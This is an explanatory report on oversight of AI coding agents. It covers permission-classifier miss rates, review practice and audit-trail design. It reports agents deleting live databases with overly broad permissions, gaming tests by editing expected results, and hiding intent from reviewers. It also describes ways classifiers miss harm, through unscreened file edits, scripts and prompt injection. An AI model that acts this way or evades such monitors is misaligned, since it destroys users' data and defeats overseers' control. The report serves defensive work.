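The 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes from 128 requests for an agent to do four kinds of infrastructure work: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do.

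The researchers ran the tasks in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools, and fixed in advance which targets each request authorised. For example, the request "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" allowed the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. A model then judged every action that changed something, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

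The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them:

| Type of action | Unsafe actions | Allowed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions the classifier checked | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The unscreened edits happened mostly because the test simulated infrastructure by keeping its lists of jobs and stored objects in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it removed the entry from the list, and auto mode treated this as routine coding. On a real cloud service, deleting a line in a local file would not usually delete the object. It could if the team used infrastructure as code, but only once something applied the edited file to the live system.

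Even so, the edits explain only the difference between 70% and 81%. The choice of scenarios probably explains most of the rest. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and forbidden targets next to each other, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that had already seemed wrong to someone. A classifier often needs to know who owns two similar jobs to tell them apart. The agent learns this from tool results, which auto mode doesn't show the classifier. Vague wording seems to matter less, since the miss rate showed no clear trend as requests became less specific.

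The classifier also wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it checked (31.9%), compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's test. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it safely completed with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues state that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests covered such different work. Deleting stored files alone accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task the rate would be 64% (37 of 58), which is still high. The results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier and the model it runs on. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of today's miss rate in ordinary use, but it gives reason not to assume that the 17% applies to work on shared infrastructure.

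### Harm hidden inside a script

A classifier can also miss harm when an ordinary-looking command runs a harmful program. Anthropic instructs the classifier to consider any script the agent has just written. But if a script was already in the project, its contents reach the agent only as a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a protected file. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which Anthropic ships. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% when there was no approval step, though the runs without approval used a different harness. On 682 broader tasks with less deliberate concealment, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%, respectively.

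In one of the hidden cases, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because nothing in the command revealed the deletion. The researchers' own system, Caper, first ran the command in an isolated container, recorded what it changed and gave the reviewing model a short report. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command.

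When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, using the same two models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden cases and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader tasks. They had paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used the same command, and Caper also blocked fewer of these harmless tasks than auto mode did (2.0% compared with 3.9%). The researchers designed both Caper and the hidden cases, so the larger gain needs independent confirmation.

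This approach works for the shop's migration if the agent can test the migration on a copy of the database. It helps less with a request to delete a cloud volume. Caper's containers have no network access, so the request would fail before its effects could be observed, although the report would still record the attempted connection. An attacker could also write a script that is harmless in a test container and does its damage later.

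### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in actual use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every level of severity it checked.

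Users or their employers chose the mode, so the comparison wasn't randomised and the two groups may have differed in experience, in the tasks they gave the agent and in how close it was to live systems. For example, someone who works on a production database might keep manual approval on because the work is dangerous.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. Manual approval would then have about 6 harmful sessions and auto mode about 7, even though the published percentage is lower for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out. The result fits Anthropic's study of testers, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

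Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack auto mode. In tests by Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. The average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode.

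### When the agent and the classifier share a blind spot

A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. If the agent wrongly attributes a job to the user because the names match, a classifier built on the same model may make the same mistake. Withholding the agent's explanation prevents the classifier from copying the agent's reasoning, but a similar model might still reach the same conclusion on its own.

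The agent and the classifier that screens its actions can be the same model. At launch, Claude Code's auto mode supported Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6, whatever model the session used, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, but Anthropic's documentation lists cases in which it falls back to the session's own model. Cursor runs its classifier on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with Anthropic's Haiku as a backup, so its agent and classifier often come from different companies.

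None of these tests measured how much the shared model matters. Ji and colleagues ran both the agent and the classifier on Sonnet 4.6, but the classifier also lacked information about who owned what, so either the shared model or the missing information could have caused the misses. Switching to a different model doesn't give the reviewer information it never receives. In the Caper tests, the agent and the reviewer came from different companies, and auto mode still missed most of the hidden harm.

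A different model may also be a weaker one. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's reports to a weaker reviewer, harm rose from 7.8% to 33.3% on the hidden cases. A sensible compromise is to use a capable reviewer from a different model family and test it on the team's own examples. Newer versions of Claude Code let users choose the classifier's model, and a team should at least avoid using the agent's own. It should also repeat the tests after changing either model, because a new agent may make mistakes that the classifier was never tested on.

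OpenAI also warns that an agent may hide its intentions. It could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well.

### Why people should still review production changes

Auto mode is a clear improvement over running an agent without any checks, which is the main comparison Anthropic makes. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

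The advice makes sense because misses are probably both more likely and more harmful there. Two missed actions in 10,000 may not matter if they affect scratch files, but at PocketOS a single call deleted the live database. Decisions about infrastructure also tend to depend on facts the classifier lacks, such as who else uses a service. Auto mode was stricter but still unreliable in the high-impact half of Ji and colleagues' requests. It blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2% in the low-impact half, and still allowed 74.7% of unsafe ones.

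A team should therefore not rely on the classifier to decide when a person gets involved. In Claude Code, the team can write a rule that always requires a person's approval for commands that deploy software or change live data. The rule checks the command but not what a script inside it does, so a harmless-looking project command could still get past it. Keeping production credentials away from the agent closes that gap, because the command then fails whatever the classifier decides. Edits to infrastructure files inside the project need a separate check because they skip the classifier.

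## Reviewing changes and keeping them reversible

Edits to infrastructure files inside the project skip Claude Code's classifier, but a team can still check them before a deployment program applies them to the live system. The agent usually works on a branch, a separate version of the code, and then opens a pull request asking to merge its work. On the way to production, the change can go through six steps:

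| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests run the code on prepared cases | Wrong results in cases someone thought to test | Requirements with no test, and faults that need real data or heavy load |
| A security scan searches for known dangerous patterns, exposed passwords and flawed packages | Common, recognisable weaknesses | Flaws in the program's own rules, such as who may delete a project |
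| A person or a model reviews the code | Misunderstood requests and poor designs | Effects that depend on code outside the change |
| An infrastructure preview lists what the deployment would create, alter or delete | Deletions that aren't obvious from the edit | What a script does when the deployment runs it |
| A staged release sends the new version to a few servers first | Crashes and errors under real traffic | Rare faults, and damage to a database that all servers share |
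| A rollback restores the earlier version | Nothing, but it shortens the time a fault lasts | Deleted data, sent emails and charged cards |

A correction to a help page may need only the tests, while a change to the shop's orders database needs all six.

### Passing tests without meeting the requirement

Tests are easy to run, so developers may be tempted to rely on them instead of reading the code. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

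Suppose the shop's failing test applies a 10% discount code to a £50 order and checks that the price is £45. An agent could make it pass by changing the expected price, or by writing code that returns £45 for that one order. It could also calculate the discount correctly but let a customer enter the same code five times and pay £29.52, which the shop never wanted but no test checks for. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

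A team can reduce this risk by running the original tests from the main branch, where the agent can't edit them, and flagging any pull request that changes a test. For important rules, such as how discounts combine, someone other than the agent should write the tests, preferably before the work starts. This takes time, and legitimate changes in behaviour will also trigger the flag. Somebody still has to read the code to notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

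### Review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

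| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

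The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but steady rates don't show that quality held up, for several reasons.

Even if the share of bad changes stays the same, making more changes produces more faults. If 1% of changes are bad, a team that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 gets 20 bad ones instead of 10. At this company, the researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times.

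A revert also depends on someone noticing the fault and choosing to undo the change instead of patching it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests busier developers more than faulty code. This comparison covered only the same author's work in the same repository for up to 14 days, so it would miss a security flaw that surfaced six months later.

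The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because late in the study the company began using AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests. A lenient review process can keep the merge rate high regardless of code quality.

### Whether agent changes get less review elsewhere

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30% in the full population. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference between fleet operators and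 other contributors.

Other studies of pull requests disagree about how closely people examine agents' work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Salerno and colleagues cite another study in which AI-co-authored pull requests merged faster and drew fewer comments and reviews. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human pull requests did, although they also merged faster. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

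These studies cover different projects and count different things as AI-written, so an overall average would mean little. A team can learn more by counting how many of its own changes merge without a human comment, particularly changes to databases, logins and deployment files.

Evidence about vulnerabilities is also mixed. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 "vibe-coded" applications, which people build by describing what they want to an AI system. That figure doesn't show whether human programmers would have done better. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) finds that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests, which draw no discussion, caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities.

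Both results could be true, because a whole application has far more places for a flaw than a single change does. The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a change that fixes one flaw and introduces another counts as having no net effect.

### What reviewers look at

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code makes them spend longer on it, but may not make them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some sections to an AI tool. Some participants saw a section with the label and others saw the same section without it.

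The label increased the time participants spent looking at a section by up to 60%, or about 15 seconds for a 25-line section. It didn't change the average distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, but many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many of the planted faults participants found, so it can't show whether the extra time helped.

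The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, and seven of them treated it as a statement of requirements and checked the code against it. This is a good reason to show the user's original request next to the code in pull requests, as well as in approval prompts.

### Automated reviewers

Automated reviewers now find many of the bugs that human reviewers catch, and many that they miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,800 review tasks from real bugs. Human reviewers had caught some of these bugs before the merge. People found the rest only later, and the researchers traced them back to the pull requests that introduced them. Each automated reviewer wrote a ranked list of findings without being told that the code contained a bug.

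On the 1,000 open-source tasks, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, identified the known bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. The second result is stronger evidence for automated review because those bugs had already got past any checks the project used.

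Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the 800 tasks from private company code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. The AI reviewers also did worse on large, varied changes and sometimes accepted misleading descriptions or comments in the code. They mostly read code rather than running it, and Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. An agent's confident but wrong summary could therefore mislead the automated reviewer as well as the human one. Prompting reviewers to explore the project more improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised costs by about 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

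The scores measure how many known bugs an AI reviewer finds, not how much time people lose on its unhelpful comments. Yang and colleagues describe an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average. In a controlled experiment they cite, expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. Reading the change before the model's comments might keep those comments from steering a human reviewer's attention. Yang and colleagues did this work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but they conclude that people still need to review code.

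An automated review is worth running on every change because it takes little human attention, but it shouldn't replace a human reviewer for changes that could delete data or expose customers, especially in private code. Small pull requests help both human and automated reviewers.

### A two-line edit that destroys a database

For infrastructure, even a careful reading of the edit may not reveal what it will do. Suppose the shop asks its agent to encrypt the orders database. The agent adds two lines to a file for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool:

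```
+ storage_encrypted = true
+ kms_key_id        = var.orders_key
```

This looks like a security improvement, and the syntax is correct. But the hosting service can turn on encryption only when it creates a database, so Terraform plans to delete the existing one and create another. Its preview includes these lines:

```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
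Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database would be empty. Depending on the settings, the service might delete the old database's automatic backups too.

Terraform can also produce the preview in a form that another program can read, with a list of actions for each resource. For this database the list contains "delete" and "create". A team can therefore write a rule that the deployment program applies before it changes anything:

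```
For each resource in the preview:
  if it is a production database, storage volume or backup
  and its list of actions includes "delete",
  stop the deployment.
```

The rule has to check for "delete" anywhere in the list, because a rule that blocked only resources whose sole action was "delete" would miss this replacement. The rule should also be stored outside the repository so that the agent can't edit it. Terraform has its own setting that prevents a resource from being destroyed, but it's in the same files the agent edits. Deletion protection at the cloud provider is safer, provided the agent's login can't turn it off.

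Sometimes a team really does want to delete a database. Someone other than the author of the change can then approve an exception that names the database and expires after one deployment. The reviewer should see a short notice above the edit, such as:

> **This change deletes the live orders database and creates an empty one.** The request was to turn on encryption. No step copies the existing orders. The last separate backup is from 02:00.

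The deployment system, not the agent, should write the first and third sentences, using the preview and the backup records. A reviewer who reads this would probably ask the agent to make an encrypted copy, test it, switch the shop over to it and keep the old database for a week.

Once someone has approved the preview, the deployment program should apply exactly that saved plan. If the live system has changed in the meantime, the program should produce a new preview and ask for approval again. This rule won't stop a deletion hidden in a script or sent directly to the cloud provider, so the limits on credentials still matter.

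### Requiring a second person

Separation of duties means that nobody can make a change and release it alone. Many teams prevent authors from approving their own pull requests, but if an agent opens the pull request from its own account, the developer who instructed it may count as an independent reviewer. The team should treat that developer as a co-author and require approval from someone else. Approval from a second agent under the same developer's control shouldn't count.

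Two disputed reports about Amazon show why the approval must be technically impossible to bypass. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, failed in one region. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on. Cord Cutters News's *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* also draws on the Financial Times and adds that Kiro had inherited an engineer's overly broad permissions, so the usual approval by several people didn't apply.

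Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro carried out the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which fits the report that a second approval was missing.

The other report, from March 2026, followed an outage of nearly six hours on Amazon's shopping site. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relay the Financial Times's account. An internal briefing reportedly linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, which junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve.

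Amazon says the reported approval requirement is false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. The approval requirement is therefore not an established precedent, but Amazon does confirm the peer review for production access.

Requiring senior engineers to review every AI-assisted change would also be hard to sustain. At the company studied by He and colleagues, senior engineers would have had to review about 90% of pull requests. Basing the requirement on what a change can affect, such as live data or customer logins, would save their attention for the changes that need it most.

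### Releasing to a few systems first

A staged release limits how many customers a fault reaches before someone notices. The shop might send 5% of orders through the new version for a day, compare the results with the old version, and then increase the share. How much this reveals depends on how many orders pass through. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* orders is:

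1 − 0.999^*n*

That gives about 39% after 500 orders and 95% after 3,000. The shop also has to monitor the right metric, because an order with too large a discount goes through without an error message. Comparing the average discount in the two versions might reveal the problem.

Some faults appear only under unusual conditions, so testing and release checks can miss them. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes Microsoft's report on a major outage of Outlook and Teams on November 13. A fix that Microsoft released in July contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before causing the outage. Microsoft said that AI agents weren't involved, so the problem isn't specific to them.

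A staged release also offers little protection for a shared database, because a migration takes effect for every server at once. It is safer to make changes that work with both the old and new code. The shop can add the discount column first, release the code that uses it, and remove anything obsolete in a later change. If the new code fails, the shop can restore the old code, which ignores the extra column. If the agent had renamed a column instead, restoring the old code would have caused a second failure.

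Rolling back code that set the wrong prices does not correct the orders customers placed while it was live. Before the release, the team should decide how it would find and correct such orders.

### Backups, delayed deletion and restore drills

Rolling back code doesn't restore deleted data, and at PocketOS the backups disappeared with the database. At least one backup should be in a separate account, and neither the agent nor the deployment program should have a login that can delete it. Some storage services can also block all deletions until a set date, even by an administrator. This costs more and can make it harder to erase a customer's personal data on request.

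The time between backups determines how much data a team can lose. If a shop's last backup is from 02:00 and an agent deletes the database at 16:00, restoring that backup loses 14 hours of orders. Continuously saving the database's log of changes can reduce the loss to minutes. A live duplicate of the database isn't a substitute for backups, because it will usually copy the deletion too.

Backups also have to go back far enough. If an agent's migration corrupts a few orders each day, nobody notices for three weeks, and backups are kept for only 14 days, every remaining backup will contain corrupted orders.

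With delayed deletion, a team can recover a deleted database without a full restore. The service cuts off access immediately but keeps the data for, say, seven days, during which someone can cancel the deletion. An agent may have permission to request a deletion, but only a person should be able to shorten the delay. The team pays for the extra storage, and an agent that deletes data to free space may not free any until the delay ends.

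A team can't be sure that its backups work until it has restored one. In a restore drill, the people who would handle a real loss rebuild the database in an isolated environment. They check that recent orders are present, run the shop's software against the copy and record how long everything takes. They may find that the backup omits uploaded files, or that the only copy of the decryption key was in the account the agent could delete. The drill is worth repeating after any major change to the database or the backup settings.

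## What an audit trail must record

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions, approvals and results that lets people reconstruct events without relying on the accounts of those involved. The shop can restore its orders from a backup, but it still has to find out what deleted them. After the PocketOS deletion, only the founder's account and the agent's explanation supported the claim that the agent was working in staging. A team has to decide what to record before an incident, because investigators can't recover details that no system kept.

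### Five questions for an investigator

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives five "dimensions" of auditability from the questions an investigator has to answer, one for each question.

| Question | Dimension | A record that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The log shows that a database command ran, but not which one |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | The log shows the attempt that succeeded, but not two earlier ones that a rule blocked |
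| Did it break a rule? | Policy checkability | The rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The log names the agent, but not who gave it the task |
| Can we trust the evidence? | Evidence integrity | Anyone with the agent's login can edit the log |

A log can have an entry for every important action and still lack the facts needed to reconstruct those actions. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions that matter, and reconstructing each one takes eight facts. If the log has an entry for all 40 but records only two of the eight facts for each, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 25%. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both. They also measure how much of a session is missing, in addition to how many phases are missing, because a log that covers nine out of ten phases might have lost one step or a thousand.

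They argue that all five dimensions are necessary because each can fail while the other four hold. They concede that they haven't proved the list complete, and they don't say what score is good enough. A team can still use the questions as a checklist, preferably on a real change to a live system.

### A record of one database change

Suppose a developer at the online shop, Berg, asks the agent to apply the discount-code migration to the live database. A colleague, Osei, approves it. A complete record might look like this:

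```
record:       4481-23   (session 4481, step 23)
requester:    t.berg
agent:        shop-coder 3.2, using its own login "agent-migrate"
model:        example-model-2026-09-01
instruction:  "Add the discount-code column to the live orders table."
earlier try:  4481-19, refused: no approval
tool call:    run_migration
arguments:    file      = 0042_add_discount_code.sql
              file hash = 9c1e...
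              database  = orders-live
rule:         R7, version 4: a change to a live database needs
              approval from someone other than the requester
approval:     A-207, r.osei, 14:11:40 UTC, for this call, once only
decision:     allowed, 14:12:08 UTC
result:       success, 14:12:10 UTC; 1 column added, 0 rows deleted
commit:       a41f09c (pull request 318)
```

The agent could edit the migration file after Osei approved it, so the record includes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. It also includes the rule's version number, because the team may have changed the rule by the time anyone investigates. As in an approval prompt, the database name should come from the connection itself, not from the agent's description. The result should come from the database.

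The harness or a separate gateway should write the record, not the agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that an agent's own records can be useful for monitoring but can't, on their own, give outsiders firm proof of what the agent did.

An audit trail must also record why an approval was given and what it covers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) treats approvals and waivers as separate events, each with its reasons and scope. The paper covers how organisations train and release models, but the same principle applies to an agent's individual tool calls. If Osei approved the migration on condition that it ran after closing time, the record should include that condition.

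### What happens without the approval field

If the approval line is deleted, rule R7 still applies, but an investigator can't tell from the remaining record whether the migration complied with it. Osei may have approved the change, or somebody may have misconfigured the rule so that the harness ran the migration without asking anyone. The word "allowed" shows only what the harness decided, not whether that decision was correct.

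Checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: complied, violated or undecidable. *Auditable Agents* proves (Proposition 1) that the outcome is undecidable if the rule depends on a fact that is missing from every entry that could have contained it. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep, but it means that recording more events in the same format can't make the rule checkable. A million entries without an approval field can't show that a person approved any of them. If a team can check ten rules and four of them depend on approvals, leaving out that field reduces the number it can check to six.

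Approval A-207 can have its own entry, as long as that entry is linked to the action's. The harness should also write "approval: none" when nobody approved an action, because a blank could also mean that the harness failed to record an approval. With "none" recorded, the investigator can establish that the migration broke the rule.

Missing approvals are a problem in existing logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which a program checked existing agent logs against rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, because it often had to treat an action as suspicious just for being a risky type. The logs came from research benchmarks, where there may have been nobody to ask for approval, so the figure is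 weak evidence about commercial products.

Proposition 1 covers only rules that a program can check from recorded facts. Checking a rule such as "The agent must not reveal anything that could identify a customer" requires judgement, however complete the record is. An approval entry can't prove that Osei read the command, but saving the text of the prompt at least shows what information Osei had, including any mistake in it.

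### Where the gaps usually are

Logs often omit earlier attempts because only the final, successful one had an effect. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocked an agent's first email. The agent changed the text, tried again and got a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent corrected a fault or worked around the check. An investigator can start from the "earlier try" line in the sample record.

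An agent may also use one approval several times when it replans, hands over a task or resumes after a crash, even if each attempt has a fresh single-use token. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend giving each approval an identifier and keeping a count of its uses in storage that the agent can't change. Osei approved only one migration, so a second run under A-207 should be easy to spot.

A blocked command never reaches the database or its log, so only the component that blocked it can record the attempt. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, requires each decision to deny an action to be recorded before the action could run, because a later entry doesn't prove that anything stopped it. For high-risk systems, it also requires an entry before and after each action that changes something outside the agent. If the shop's harness records that it allowed the migration and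 then crashes, the missing second entry shows that someone needs to check the database.

Handovers between agents hide who started a task. Suppose Berg's agent asks a second agent to prepare the database, and the second agent uses another company's add-on to run the command. A log of the last step names the add-on or the second agent, but not Berg. Even Aegis, a program that checks and records tool calls, records the agent that made the call and its session, but not the whole chain behind it. Each handover needs its own entry with the original requester, the task, the permissions passed on and the identifiers of both sessions.

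If ten developers and three agents all deploy through a shared service account called "deploy", the database log records every change under "deploy", so it can't show which of them made it. Matching log entries to sessions by time works only if sessions don't overlap. Separate logins solve this, but some older systems allow only one. In that case, a gateway can hold the shared login and attach the session number to each request, provided the agent can't choose the number itself.

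Long sessions create another gap, because harnesses summarise older messages to save space. A summary may drop a limit the user set at the start, such as "don't touch the live database". In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept only 17% of such limits on average. The record therefore needs to include the user's original words and the contents of the agent's context when it acted. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the agent ignored the limit or no longer had it.

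### A scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, to find out how common these problems are. Their scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues argue that such weaknesses make a record less reliable. If a tool runs whatever text the model supplies, an attacker may be able to make it do something that its log entry doesn't describe. If agents don't verify each other's identity, the log may attribute an action to the wrong agent. This is plausible, but the scan didn't test any logs, and the number of flaws in a project doesn't establish whether it records approvals. The researchers accept that their evidence is indirect.

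They also call the scan a "lower bound", which is misleading if readers take it to mean at least 617 real flaws. The scanner placed only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plugins, so the share may differ for the six projects, but the result is a reason to be cautious about raw counts.

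The choice of projects further limits the result. None of the six is a commercial product. One, Generative Agents, simulates human behaviour, and another, MLAgentBench, is a benchmark. The researchers also built the scanner themselves. A more direct study would have agents perform known actions, including some that break the rules, and then ask investigators to answer the five questions using only the logs.

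### Commit links, monitoring data and draft formats

GitHub already provides part of such a record for its cloud agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each Copilot commit (a saved code change) names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also included a permanent link to the session logs, which show the tools Copilot used and what GitHub calls its internal reasoning. The commits are also digitally signed.

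A reviewer who finds an odd line in the migration file can therefore look up how it got there. The link from commit to logs covers only work that ends in a commit, so it is not the "complete audit trail" that Wang (2026) calls it in *Copilot Coding Agent Observability*. If an agent deletes a database with a direct command, there is no commit to link from. The co-author line shows who started the task, but a team has to look in the pull request's reviews to see who approved the result. The commit also doesn't show when the migration ran on the live database, so the deployment system has to record that along with the commit's identifier, as in the sample record. The link is useful only while the logs exist, so a team should check how long GitHub keeps them.

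A team that uses agents from several companies needs common field names in its audit trail. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises monitoring data, is developing them for model calls, agent steps and tool calls. Some products already use them. For example, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, says Claude Code can send data that identifies the conversation, model and tool.

The field names aren't settled, however. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by August 21. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. An investigator who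 searches a year of logs for only the new name would miss the older entries. Storing the version of the conventions with each entry avoids this by showing which name the entry uses.

Monitoring data also serves a different purpose. Engineers use it to find slow or failing steps, so it may omit the facts an investigator needs. Shah and Kathrotia compared log formats on 240 simulated runs, half of them with planted faults such as a reused approval or a forgotten instruction:

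| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style records | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| The researchers' fuller records | 98.3% | 0% |

The OpenTelemetry-style records caused false alarms because they didn't preserve approvals, so authorised actions looked suspicious. The researchers chose faults that their own format was designed to reveal, so its near-perfect score isn't surprising and may not hold in real use. The comparison is better evidence that a list of tool calls, which many teams would call an audit log, leaves out much of what matters.

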